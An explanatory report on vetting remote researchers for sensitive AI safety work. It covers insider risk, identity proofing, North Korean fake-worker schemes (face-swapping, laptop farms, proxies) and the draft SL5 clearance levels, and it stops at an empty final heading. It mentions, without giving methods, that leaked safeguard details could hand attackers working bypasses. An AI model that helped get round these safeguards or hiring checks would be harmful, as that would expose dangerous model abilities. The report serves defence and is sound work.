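# Vetting remote researchers for security-sensitive AI safety work

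## Sensitive safety work and what distance changes

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of this work needs nobody's permission, because anyone can use or download many models. Some of it needs material that AI companies keep private, such as unreleased models, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and details of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack. Whoever holds this material, usually a company or a government safety institute, has to decide whom to trust with it. Vetting is any process that gathers evidence about a person for that decision.

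The decision gets harder when the person is a remote researcher, someone who works mainly away from the organisation's premises, often from another country, as an employee, contractor, fellow or grantee. The people who decide may never have met the applicant. Many established practices of personnel security, the discipline that manages the risk from trusted people, also have little empirical evidence behind them, as Martin and Mercer (2025) concede in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Martin knows the field from the inside, having once headed the British government's protective security agency.

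### The ladder of sensitive material

How much a researcher needs to see depends on the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester see and alter everything the model computes on the way to an answer. The company can also share more or less information about its training data, its own test results and its safeguards. These kinds of access and information can be ranked roughly by the harm a leak could do.

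| Material | Example task | Harm from a leak or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public models and published papers | Measure how often a released chatbot gives false medical advice | None beyond what anyone could already do, so no vetting |
| Unreleased models | Test before launch whether a new model will help plan a cyberattack | Someone uses abilities that the public does not yet have |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Read transcripts of tests on biological weapons and check the company's scoring | Details about pathogens, or the methods that drew them out of the model, reach people who want them |
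| Safeguard details | Look for prompts that slip past a filter whose thresholds the tester knows | Attackers get working bypasses |
| Model weights | Alter the model's internals to look for hidden behaviour | A thief runs the model anywhere, with the safeguards stripped out |

The rungs overlap. A list of the safeguards a company uses is fairly harmless, and Charnock and colleagues class it as minimal disclosure, but the filter's exact settings and the company's collection of adversarial prompts could help an attacker a lot. An unreleased model may also come in a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A hostile tester could ask that version for help with a cyberattack without leaking anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the same worry about company staff, who could use an advanced internal model to develop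 bioweapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

Early access to unreleased models has probably become more sensitive. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at the two companies think some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. A company that shares such a model early risks more than its commercial secrets.

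The weights at the top are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks like those of openly published models, but potentially with none of the mitigations. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that research-related intellectual property has been stolen from at least two leading AI companies, and that many more cases have probably not been made public.

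A researcher in another country usually does not need a copy of a model's weights to study it in depth. The company can provide access to the model's internals through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. This arrangement still carries some risk. A tester may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture from next-word probabilities alone, and fuller access raises the chance of reconstructing some of the weights.

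Evaluators may also have little time with a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the non-profit evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Vetting that takes months is useful for a test that short only if the organisation has finished it beforehand.

### Insider risk

Someone who receives this material becomes an insider. The British security authority NPSA used to reserve the word for people who exploit their access or intend to. Since May 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, because people can also cause harm without intending to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives nearly the same definition and explicitly includes contractors. Martin and Mercer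 define an insider more narrowly, as someone who betrays trust. The broader definition seems better for vetting, since a leaked file does the same damage whatever the motive. Insider risk is therefore the risk that a person with authorised access causes harm, whether deliberately, under coercion or through carelessness.

A deliberate insider knows the rules and breaks them for money, revenge, a foreign government or a cause. Some plan to do this before they are hired. Anthropic expects to keep encountering job applicants with false identities, according to a securities filing described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Others decide to do it years into the job.

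A coerced insider acts under threat or blackmail. The same filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A researcher whose parents live under a hostile government may be honest and still be exposed to this. It is unclear how common such coercion is. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) found that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 malicious insiders, 14% of its cases, but that number includes people who willingly took a bribe.

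Carelessness is the most common form of insider threat. CISA distinguishes negligent people, who know the policy and ignore it, from those who make accidental mistakes, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. One example of carelessness is a remote researcher copying test transcripts to a personal cloud folder to work on a train. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article based largely on research at PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre, ranks careless and negligent insiders as the most frequent, followed by malicious ones and then coerced ones. So a search for criminal records or foreign ties, however thorough, misses the most likely source of trouble, which training and tight limits on access do more to address.

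A principled leak and a sloppy one can be hard to tell apart from outside. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, and "mishandling" could describe either kind of leak.

### What vetting tries to find out

People speak of vetting as one judgement, but it mixes three questions:

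- Is this the person they claim to be?
- Are they trustworthy now?
- Will they stay trustworthy?

Documents and faces are evidence of identity. Records, referees and interviews are evidence of present character, but only once identity is secure, because a spotless background check on a stolen identity describes the victim of the theft. Nothing an employer collects before the start date can settle how the person will behave later. Martin and Mercer therefore divide protective measures into "pre-trust" ones, such as screening, and "in-trust" ones, such as monitoring and support after the person has access.

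Historically, insiders who turned after they were hired have been a bigger problem than those who were hostile from the start. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War, all but one, Ana Montes, appear to have entered government employment without hostile intent, according to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*. The rest were rightly cleared at first, but later ran into debt, grievance or divided loyalty. Some treated the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity, and planned to leave government before the next one.

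That ratio is not a safe guide to remote hiring. It covers government employees who had passed initial screening, so it leaves out any infiltrators whom the screening turned away, and it also omits spies who were never caught. Infiltration is less risky at a distance, because a false applicant for a remote job risks a rejected video call, rather than arrest after turning up under a false name. The opponent may also be a state. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government for *AI Security Priorities*, and conclude that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle alone. They recommend that companies and governments work together on several measures, including vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities.

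### What physical presence supplies

An organisation that employs people in an office gets several kinds of assurance with almost no extra effort, and seldom has to list them. Distance affects each one differently.

When a researcher works on site, someone compares their face with their passport on the first day, and the same person comes back every morning. In remote hiring, the employer sees both the face and the passport through a camera. This weakens the first check, but it makes it even harder to know that the same person is still there later. The person who passed the interview may not be the one who does the work, and fake remote workers exploit this gap.

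**Control of the device and the room.** In an office, the employer owns the computer, the network and the walls. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building other staff cannot enter. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) allows only people in its highest vetting tier to enter the "Red Zone" without an escort, and it applies a two-person rule there.

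An employer keeps much of its control over the device when a researcher works remotely. It can ship a locked-down laptop, record which files the researcher opens, and set the account to expire on a fixed date. But it loses control over the room, where someone could photograph the screen or a relative could read over the researcher's shoulder without leaving a trace in any log. Insiders also take sensitive material out of offices. In one study from the PERSEREC programme, 73% of the insiders who removed sensitive material used no technology to do it. Most often they hid it in a bag or under their clothes, and eleven people memorised what they wanted. An office offers little more protection than a home against memorisation.

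**Daily observation by colleagues.** People who work in the same office notice when someone starts drinking, stops talking to the team or takes a sudden interest in another group's project. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) says line managers are often the first to see unusual behaviour. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* says that in most insider incidents, somebody in the organisation had noticed a worrying sign but either didn't report it or reported it to people who mishandled the report. MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a study of how employees respond to insider-threat incidents, found that they reported no more than 39% of them.

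Sharing an office reveals less about a colleague than it seems to, but working remotely reveals even less. A remote team can learn a fair amount about a researcher's work from code, messages and scheduled calls, but very little about the person's life. A researcher under pressure from a third party can seem normal during a weekly hour-long call.

**Reach of the local courts.** When an employee lives near the office, the employer can sue them, the police can arrest them, and their home and bank account are within the jurisdiction. Knowing this presumably deters some people. The courts' reach depends on where the person is at the time, which is why US prosecutors emphasized a flight to Saudi Arabia, a country without an extradition treaty, in the case covered by ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The accused man's lawyers say he had planned to spend paternity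 leave there. A researcher abroad is also within reach of local courts, and in a friendly country with working extradition those may serve nearly as well. Elsewhere, a signed contract may be close to unenforceable. Of the four things, this one varies most with the country, and the employer can do least about it.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

No check settles any of the three questions outright. A check shifts the odds, and two ideas from probability describe by how much.

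The base rate is the share of applicants who are hostile before anyone looks at the individual. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more often that evidence appears for hostile applicants than for honest ones. If it appears ten times as often, the ratio is 10. If both groups produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the evidence is worthless, however impressive it looks in a file. A ratio below 1 counts in the applicant's favour. Bayes' rule joins the two ideas:

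posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, so 1 in 100 becomes 1 to 99. The posterior odds are the odds a reasonable person should assign after seeing the evidence.

A smoke alarm shows how this works. Suppose a kitchen has one evening with a fire for every 10,000 without. The alarm goes off on 95 of every 100 evenings with a fire and on 1 of every 100 without one, mostly because of toast. Its likelihood ratio is 95, so when it sounds, the odds of a fire rise from 1:10,000 to about 1:105. There is still almost certainly no fire, but getting up to look is sensible because it takes only a few seconds and a fire could destroy the house.

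Espionage is rarer than the kitchen fire in this example. The 200 or so convicted American spies came from more than 20 million people with security clearances, about 1 in 100,000, and *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* concludes that no valid predictive model is possible for events so infrequent. That rate is a poor guide to remote applicants because it counts only convicted spies among people who had already passed vetting. An open advertisement for a remote job can draw anyone with an internet connection, including applicants with false identities, so the prior probability of espionage could easily be many times higher. It will also differ between that pool and, say, former colleagues of existing staff.

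Likelihood ratios are just as easy to misjudge. The same article repeats an industry figure that 75% of criminal prosecutions over insider threats involved remote workers, but the figure dates from the years after 2020, when many office workers were working from home. If 75% of comparable honest employees also worked remotely, the likelihood ratio is 1; if only 25% did, it is 3. Without knowing that share, we can't treat the figure as evidence that remote workers are less trustworthy.

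## Proving the identity of a remote applicant

Vetting starts with identity proofing, which means establishing that an applicant is the real person whose name and documents they present. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for this in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, last revised in July 2025. The guidelines cover people who use government computer systems, so AI companies don't have to follow them. They are still a good benchmark, because NIST ranks the checks by strength and states what each one has to achieve.

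### From passport to login

Suppose a safety organisation in London wants to hire a researcher in Nairobi whom none of its staff has met. If it followed the *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* in NIST's guidelines, it would go through four steps.

The organisation would start by collecting identity documents, which NIST grades as fair, strong or superior. A student or employee card is fair, and a passport with an electronic chip can be superior. The organisation would also record the applicant's core details, including at least one government identifier, such as a passport number.

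The organisation then validates the evidence by checking that the document is genuine and its details are correct. The issuing state cryptographically signs the data on a passport's chip, and a forger can't imitate the signature without the state's secret key. A passport counts as superior if the organisation verifies this signature, but as strong at best if the applicant only holds it up to a webcam. The chip is especially useful for overseas applicants. A British employer may have no way to look someone up in Kenyan records, but a phone with the right app can read a passport chip anywhere.

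Photographs of documents are much weaker evidence. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes two employees at one company who had each sent in photos of a Chinese identity card. The security company Huntress noticed the same physical damage on the back of the card in both sets of photos, because they showed the same card. Someone who reviewed only one employee's file could not have noticed the match.

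Next, the organisation matches the document to a live person. Software can compare the applicant's face with the portrait in the passport, or a trained agent can do it by eye. If the agent works over video, the applicant must stay in view the whole time. The organisation must also guard against injection, in which an applicant replaces the camera feed with doctored footage. NIST requires agents to know the signs of coercion, since someone off camera may be controlling what the applicant does.

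A weaker method is for the organisation to post a code to the applicant's address and have the applicant send it back, without any check of the applicant's face. NIST accepts this at its middle level, but warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter.

Finally, the organisation binds the person to an account by giving them an authenticator, such as a hardware security key, to log in with. If it does this in a separate session, it has to confirm that the same person has come back, either with a code or by comparing their face or fingerprint with a sample from the first session. It also sends a notice to an address it has checked, so that a victim of identity theft could learn of the theft. After that, each login shows that someone has the key but doesn't establish who they are.

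### What the highest level requires

NIST combines these steps into three identity assurance levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One document, fair or better | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Setting | Online or on site, with or without an agent | Same as level 1 | On site, with an agent |
| Biometric sample kept on file | Not required | Not required | Required |
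| First authenticator | Enrolled online, posted to a checked address, or handed over on site | Same as level 1 | Handed over or enrolled on site, with an agent |

Level 3 requires no better documents than level 2. It mainly adds control over the room and the camera. The agent can either sit with the applicant or appear by video at a kiosk that the organisation doing the proofing controls. In person, the agent also checks the applicant's fingers for putty or glue before taking prints. The kiosk has its own scanners and sensors, technicians inspect it for tampering, and the agent must be able to see everything the applicant does during the checks.

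Earlier versions of the guidelines called the kiosk method "supervised remote" proofing, but a video call from the applicant's home doesn't qualify, even if an agent watches the whole time. The researcher in Nairobi could reach level 2 at most from home, and would have to travel to a kiosk or an office to reach a higher level.

### The North Korean scheme

The best-documented attack on remote hiring comes from North Korea. The state directs skilled IT workers, many of them living in China, Russia, Southeast Asia or Africa, to take remote jobs under other people's names and send their pay home. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that this earns the regime $800 million a year. According to an FBI public notice from October, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), there are thousands of these workers, and the government takes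 85–90% of their earnings.

The most widely quoted count comes from CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025). The security company found that the North Korean IT workers it calls Famous Chollima had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the twelve months to June 2025, a rise of 220%, which implies about 100 companies the year before. Elsewhere, the report describes the 320 as incidents that CrowdStrike's own staff investigated, as does CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike investigated 320 North Korean IT worker cases in the past year*. The figure is therefore one firm's caseload, and the true total is almost certainly higher. Some of the rise may also come from employers looking harder.

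The figures from 2026 are consistent with the earlier ones, but none of them is a count of false employees, because the group also broke into cryptocurrency companies by other means. CrowdStrike reported early in 2026 that the group's activity more than doubled in 2025. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes to the group 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions against technology firms, in which a person works by hand inside the victim's network. The Indian broadcaster NDTV says the 47% figure covers April 2025 to May 2026. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) lists the group among the most prevalent attackers in all nine world regions it maps.

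The workers steal some identities and invent others. Security Alliance, which monitored several of the workers, saw them use AI to alter personal photos. The FBI says they also rent other people's social media and professional networking accounts, which often contain years of genuine activity.

CrowdStrike rates it "very likely" that the workers use live face-swapping software on video calls. It saw them seek help with such software, download a face-swapping app and pay for the premium version. The software could let one person interview for the same job more than once, with a different face each time. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, which draws on video of the workers themselves, also shows some of them repeating AI-generated interview answers word for word.

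A successful applicant has to receive a company laptop at a plausible address, so the scheme relies on local helpers, whom the FBI calls facilitators. A facilitator receives the laptop and keeps it online at home while the worker controls it from abroad. Some use a small device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet, so that the employer sees an ordinary laptop on a home connection. HR Dive reports that US investigators seized more than 70 laptops and other devices when they searched eight locations in October 2024. The FBI says the workers have since spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that losing one location does less damage. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that was still working this way when the security firm Nisos infiltrated it.

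The person doing the work may not be North Korean. North Korean workers often hold three or four jobs at once, and the FBI says they increasingly hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. They also apply for jobs outside programming. The five people in Huntress's 2026 cases worked in IT, sales and marketing, and healthcare.

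Even impostors who only want a salary can expose a safety team's work. The FBI says these workers almost always take data, because most of them have to record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. The recordings end up on machines the employer has never seen. Recorded Future also found that they recorded internal meetings. If such a person were testing an unreleased model's safeguards, the recording would include every working bypass they found, even if nobody in Pyongyang had asked for it.

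### False applicants at AI companies

In the securities filing mentioned earlier for its warning about future applicants, Anthropic also wrote that "we have been" targeted by people seeking jobs under false identities, in a passage that Constantin quotes. This is better evidence than a warning about what might happen, which is weak evidence because companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, the sentence doesn't include any numbers, identify a country or make clear whether any of the applicants got the job.

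Confirmed cases of someone being hired under a false name are harder to find at dedicated AI safety organisations. This isn't very reassuring, because CrowdStrike and Huntress mostly don't name their clients, and a small non-profit that discovered an impostor would have little reason to announce it.

The number of false applicants an AI safety organisation should expect depends on who is applying. The FBI says North Korean workers pay freelancers to apply by hand to as many open positions as possible. An open advertisement for a remote engineer will therefore get more false applications than one would expect from the number of impostors. A post that requires published research on, for example, the internals of language models should attract fewer.

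Other states have more reason to want the material itself. CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms to groups linked to China, and says these groups are after AI capabilities. This figure and the 47% for North Korea measure different things, so they can't be added together. The FBI says North Korea is the only country to put national-level resources into infiltrating companies with teams of false employees. But a government that wanted one person inside an AI company wouldn't need a team, and a single careful impostor would be much harder to notice than thousands of hurried ones.

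### Meeting in person

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly in July, recommends in-person interviews as one way to strengthen identity checks. Meeting applicants defeats face-swapping software and exposes anyone who looks nothing like the photo in the passport they stole. It also requires an attacker to travel and accept some risk of arrest.

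But the same alert warns that the workers increasingly send proxies to interviews, and even to in-person meetings with employers, "to create a false sense of trust". The FBI's October notice adds that workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities, take drug tests and submit fingerprints. An employer who met one of these stand-ins would still not know who would be logging in.

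Asking new hires to collect their laptop has a similar weakness, because a facilitator can collect it, take it home and leave the security key plugged in. Collection does stop the crudest version of the scheme, in which a recruit asks the employer to post the laptop to an unfamiliar address. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guidance for employers, counts a mismatch between the claimed home, the identity documents and the shipping address as a warning sign. Collection also lets the organisation enrol the security key face to face, as level 3 requires.

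The in-person meeting may be the hardest part for an honest applicant overseas to arrange. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that people applying for US visas now face additional scrutiny, including reviews of their social media. An American company may find it easier to send an employee to the applicant, or to have a trusted office in the applicant's country check their identity.

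### Supervised video

Asking for a live call takes little effort, and the applicant's reaction can be informative, since Skadden notes that the workers are reluctant to join live video or spontaneous verification calls. CrowdStrike recommends adding "deepfake challenges", which ask the applicant to do something that face-swapping software handles badly, such as passing a hand in front of their face. These tricks will probably stop working as the software improves, so an employer who relies on them has to keep finding new ones.

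A kiosk is a more lasting solution because the applicant doesn't control the camera and so can't insert a false picture. It doesn't protect against a stand-in who comes in person and presents their own passport.

### Checking again after hiring

The FBI now advises companies to practise "identity in depth", which means layering many weak checks and repeating them for as long as the person works there. Some of the evidence is technical. A company laptop logs the devices plugged into it, and these logs helped expose the workers in Huntress's cases. Remote-desktop software on a machine that should have only one user is another clue.

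Working hours can help too, but they can easily make honest remote staff look suspicious. Huntress reviewed six months of account logs for three supposed Chinese nationals at a healthcare organisation. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang, but also in Seoul and Tokyo. A researcher in Seoul who worked for the London organisation would produce the same peak, and might well use a virtual private network, as the three did. Huntress had stronger evidence than working hours, including connections through a hosting service that caters to criminals.

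The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. Suppose 5 of a company's 500 remote staff are impostors, and a monitoring rule flags all 5 along with 2% of the honest staff. The company then has about 15 suspects, about 10 of whom are innocent. If the rule relies on foreign connections and odd hours, the innocent suspects will mostly be people who live abroad. Lists of suspicious names are worse, since they can also block the people whose identities the impostors stole.

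Face checks are more precise. An organisation that keeps a biometric sample, as NIST requires at level 3, can compare it with the person on a video call months later. This catches a worker who took over from someone else after the interview, unless the original person comes back for the check. A facilitator can easily join a call that the employer announced a week ahead. Surprise calls are harder to cover, particularly if a colleague uses them to discuss last week's results, but a worker who has recorded every meeting can still brief the facilitator or feed them answers during the call.

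### When a real person lends a real identity

An applicant who lends their identity to someone else is the hardest case for all of these measures. The passport is genuine, the signature on its chip is valid, the face and fingerprints match, and the criminal-record check comes back clean. The notice that the organisation sends to the applicant's address doesn't help, because the lender already knows about the arrangement. The process correctly establishes that the applicant is who they claim to be, but the employer is wrong to assume that this person will do the work.

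Many lenders are not committed to the scheme. The FBI says the workers look for Americans under financial stress, tell them elaborate cover stories, and sometimes threaten violence to keep them from stopping. Courts can at least reach a local lender, and warnings that the practice is illegal may deter some people. An employer is less likely to benefit from either when the lender lives in a country whose police have no interest in the case.

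An organisation can make lending an identity less profitable. The North Korean scheme makes money because a worker can hold several jobs and a facilitator can look after several laptops with little effort. If the employer calls without notice, expects the researcher at a meeting every few months and asks them to defend their work in front of colleagues, the person lending the identity has to be available nearly all the time and understand the research. That probably wipes out the profit on an ordinary salary. A government that wanted an unreleased model could still afford it, but it would have to pay a capable person to hold the job full time. It might as well have that person do the work under their own name and pass on what they see, which identity proofing cannot detect.

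## Background checks at AI companies and a proposed private clearance ladder

A spy who applies under their own name can pass every identity check. To learn more about an applicant, employers usually run a background check, in which they search records and ask referees about the person's history. This can show whether the applicant described their past truthfully, and sometimes whether that past gives reason for concern.

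### What companies check

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the checks the company may run before it makes a formal offer to an employee or contractor based in the United States. The company may ask referees to confirm the applicant's jobs and qualifications, and may search lists of sanctioned people and "politically exposed persons" (senior officials and others whose position makes bribery a concern). For some roles, it also runs a basic criminal records check where the law allows.

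These checks suit ordinary business risks better than espionage. Anthropic's reasons for searching the sanctions lists include bribery, money laundering, tax evasion and bad publicity. The search won't find a North Korean worker who applies under an American's name. Referees are more useful, particularly if the employer looks up their contact details itself, since an applicant could supply an accomplice's phone number.

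A clean criminal record is weak evidence that an applicant is honest, because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to choose someone with convictions. Suppose 90% of honest applicants and 85% of hostile ones have no record. A clean result then multiplies the odds that an applicant is hostile by 85/90, or about 0.94. Odds of 1 to 99 before the check become about 1 to 105 after it.

Anthropic's list doesn't include a search for debts or an interview about foreign contacts. But a privacy notice doesn't describe a whole security programme, and the company may well check people who can access model weights more thoroughly. The notice also covers face and voice data, which volunteers provide for product development and testing. It doesn't mention using this data to confirm that the same person is still doing the job months later.

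Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that describe how they will protect dangerous models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo found that these frameworks, as they stood in 2025, contained little about insider threats. Nevo co-wrote the 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that defined five security levels for AI companies. In Nevo's reading, Google DeepMind planned only the second level, which doesn't protect against insider threats, for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI made no commitment to concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These were minimum public promises, and either company may have done more.

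The European Union asks for more in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories should protect their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. The measures include training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control that access. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same objective.

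The code ties these checks to the weights. They might therefore not cover a remote researcher who only sends prompts to an unreleased model, even though that person could obtain transcripts of dangerous answers.

### Records in other countries

Background checks are weaker when an applicant's history spans several countries. Suppose the researcher in Nairobi studied in Germany and then worked in India for three years. The London organisation can probably confirm the degree with the university and the job with the former employer. Criminal records are harder to check because the authorities in many countries give a criminal record certificate only to the person it describes. The organisation has to rely on the applicant to request the certificate and then check that it is genuine.

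A search can miss a record because a local court keeps its files on paper or a clerk spelled the name differently. An investigator who finds nothing can't always tell whether the person has a clean history or the search failed. If the search would have failed for honest and hostile applicants alike, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A foreign government that wants to place someone inside an AI company can issue them a clean record and arrange a real job at a cooperative firm, with a manager who will vouch for them. Foreign records are therefore least trustworthy in the cases that worry security staff most. Requesting them can also endanger an honest applicant, because the request may alert a hostile government that one of its citizens is about to get access to sensitive AI work.

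Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a private company may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it. The applicant's consent isn't enough unless that law makes it sufficient. Member states therefore differ in what an employer may ask. A company that follows the EU code may have to do some background checks without criminal records and rely on referees and interviews instead.

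### California's disclosure law

Many of the leading US AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Act requires an employer that has an outside firm prepare an investigative report on a job candidate to tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The candidate can also ask to see the report.

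Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. He argued that employers should not have to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment of them. If a candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, the service would learn from the assessment what the investigator noticed and missed, and could prepare its next candidate better. The assessment might also expose someone who spoke in confidence.

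This is a serious problem. The duties that Just Security describes prevent a company from keeping the report secret from the candidate, but they don't forbid the company from asking about foreign ties. It is unclear how many companies have dropped a check for this reason.

The privacy case for the law is that investigators make mistakes, and the candidate is often the only person who can spot them. An investigator might confuse a researcher with someone of the same name who works at a military university, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. A candidate who never sees the report could lose the job without learning why, and then lose the next one if another employer uses the same firm.

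Ties to China are also common among honest AI researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, according to Just Security. A firm that treats a Chinese degree or relatives in China as a warning sign will flag a large part of the field, and nearly all of those people will be innocent.

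Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. That would solve Lyons's problem, but candidates for those roles would lose the chance to correct errors. A less drastic change would let the employer withhold its sources and analysis while still showing the candidate the facts it relied on, such as the relatives and former employers that the investigator identified.

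### Five sensitivity levels

Government clearances go much further than these checks, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes a private system modeled on them. "SL5" is the highest of the five security levels in the RAND study, at which a company could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

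The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wrote the draft with advice from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has to comply with the draft today, and advising on it doesn't commit Anthropic or OpenAI to follow it. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that even current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5.

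Under the draft, a company gives every position a Sensitivity Level (SenL) based on how much access it has to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold set by the company. An ordinary corporate job is SenL-1, and a custodian of model weights is SenL-5. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever its duties change significantly. Staff of outside developers also get levels.

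| Level | Vetting before access | Rescreening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with deeper checks | More often as the level rises | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, with deeper checks | More often as the level rises | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
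| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their referees | More often as the level rises | Adds notice of travel and acknowledgement that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Same kinds of interview as SenL-4 | Every 13 months | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone, including people at SenL-1, fills in the disclosure form. The Task Force calls it a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire in which applicants for US security clearances report their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and finances. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use.

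The private form is somewhat weaker than the government's SF-86 because lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks only the job. Government investigators can also compare the answers with intelligence files. Still, a detailed private form gives an impostor many more facts to keep consistent, and an interviewer can ask about them again later. The interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are probably the most valuable addition for remote applicants, since former colleagues can describe how someone behaved even in countries with poor records.

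The rescreening intervals are much shorter than the five-year gap that some American spies exploited. Over five years, a company following the draft would rescreen someone at SenL-1 three times and someone at SenL-5 four times. It would also rescreen anyone who moves to a higher-level job or whose behaviour triggers an alert. The interval differs little between the top and bottom levels, so the depth of each check matters more than its frequency. A researcher on a six-month fellowship would leave before any scheduled rescreening, so the company would depend on the first check and on monitoring.

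Some of the obligations are awkward to apply to people living abroad. An American in San Francisco can report foreign contacts because they are the exception. But if "foreign" means non-American, the researcher in Nairobi would have to report almost everyone they know, and the company would learn little from the list. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or who work in offices outside the United States, to an equivalent standard.

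The company may give someone provisional access during vetting, but it must add other controls to compensate. Provisional access could help with very short evaluations. The draft leaves the choice of controls to a separate document on the SenL framework.

### Two people in the room

The Task Force combines vetting with access controls, even at SenL-5. Its "Red Zones" are protected rooms that hold every system with access to covered models and related secrets. Two authorised people must be present in them at all times. Someone at SenL-5 must continuously escort any SenL-4 visitor, and the company logs everything the visitor does.

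Commands that perform sensitive operations on covered models, or on the cryptographic keys that protect them, similarly need approval from two people. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

The draft gives the limits of private vetting as one reason for two-person approval. If only 1 in 200 vetted custodians is hostile and the company picks two at random, the chance that both are hostile is 1 in 40,000, provided that their loyalties are independent. The real protection is smaller, because a foreign service that has recruited one custodian may use that person to recruit another, and a hostile custodian can sometimes talk an honest one into approving a harmful request. NIST, whose catalogue of security controls the draft builds on, suggests rotating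 the pairs to make collusion harder.

### Working from home under the draft

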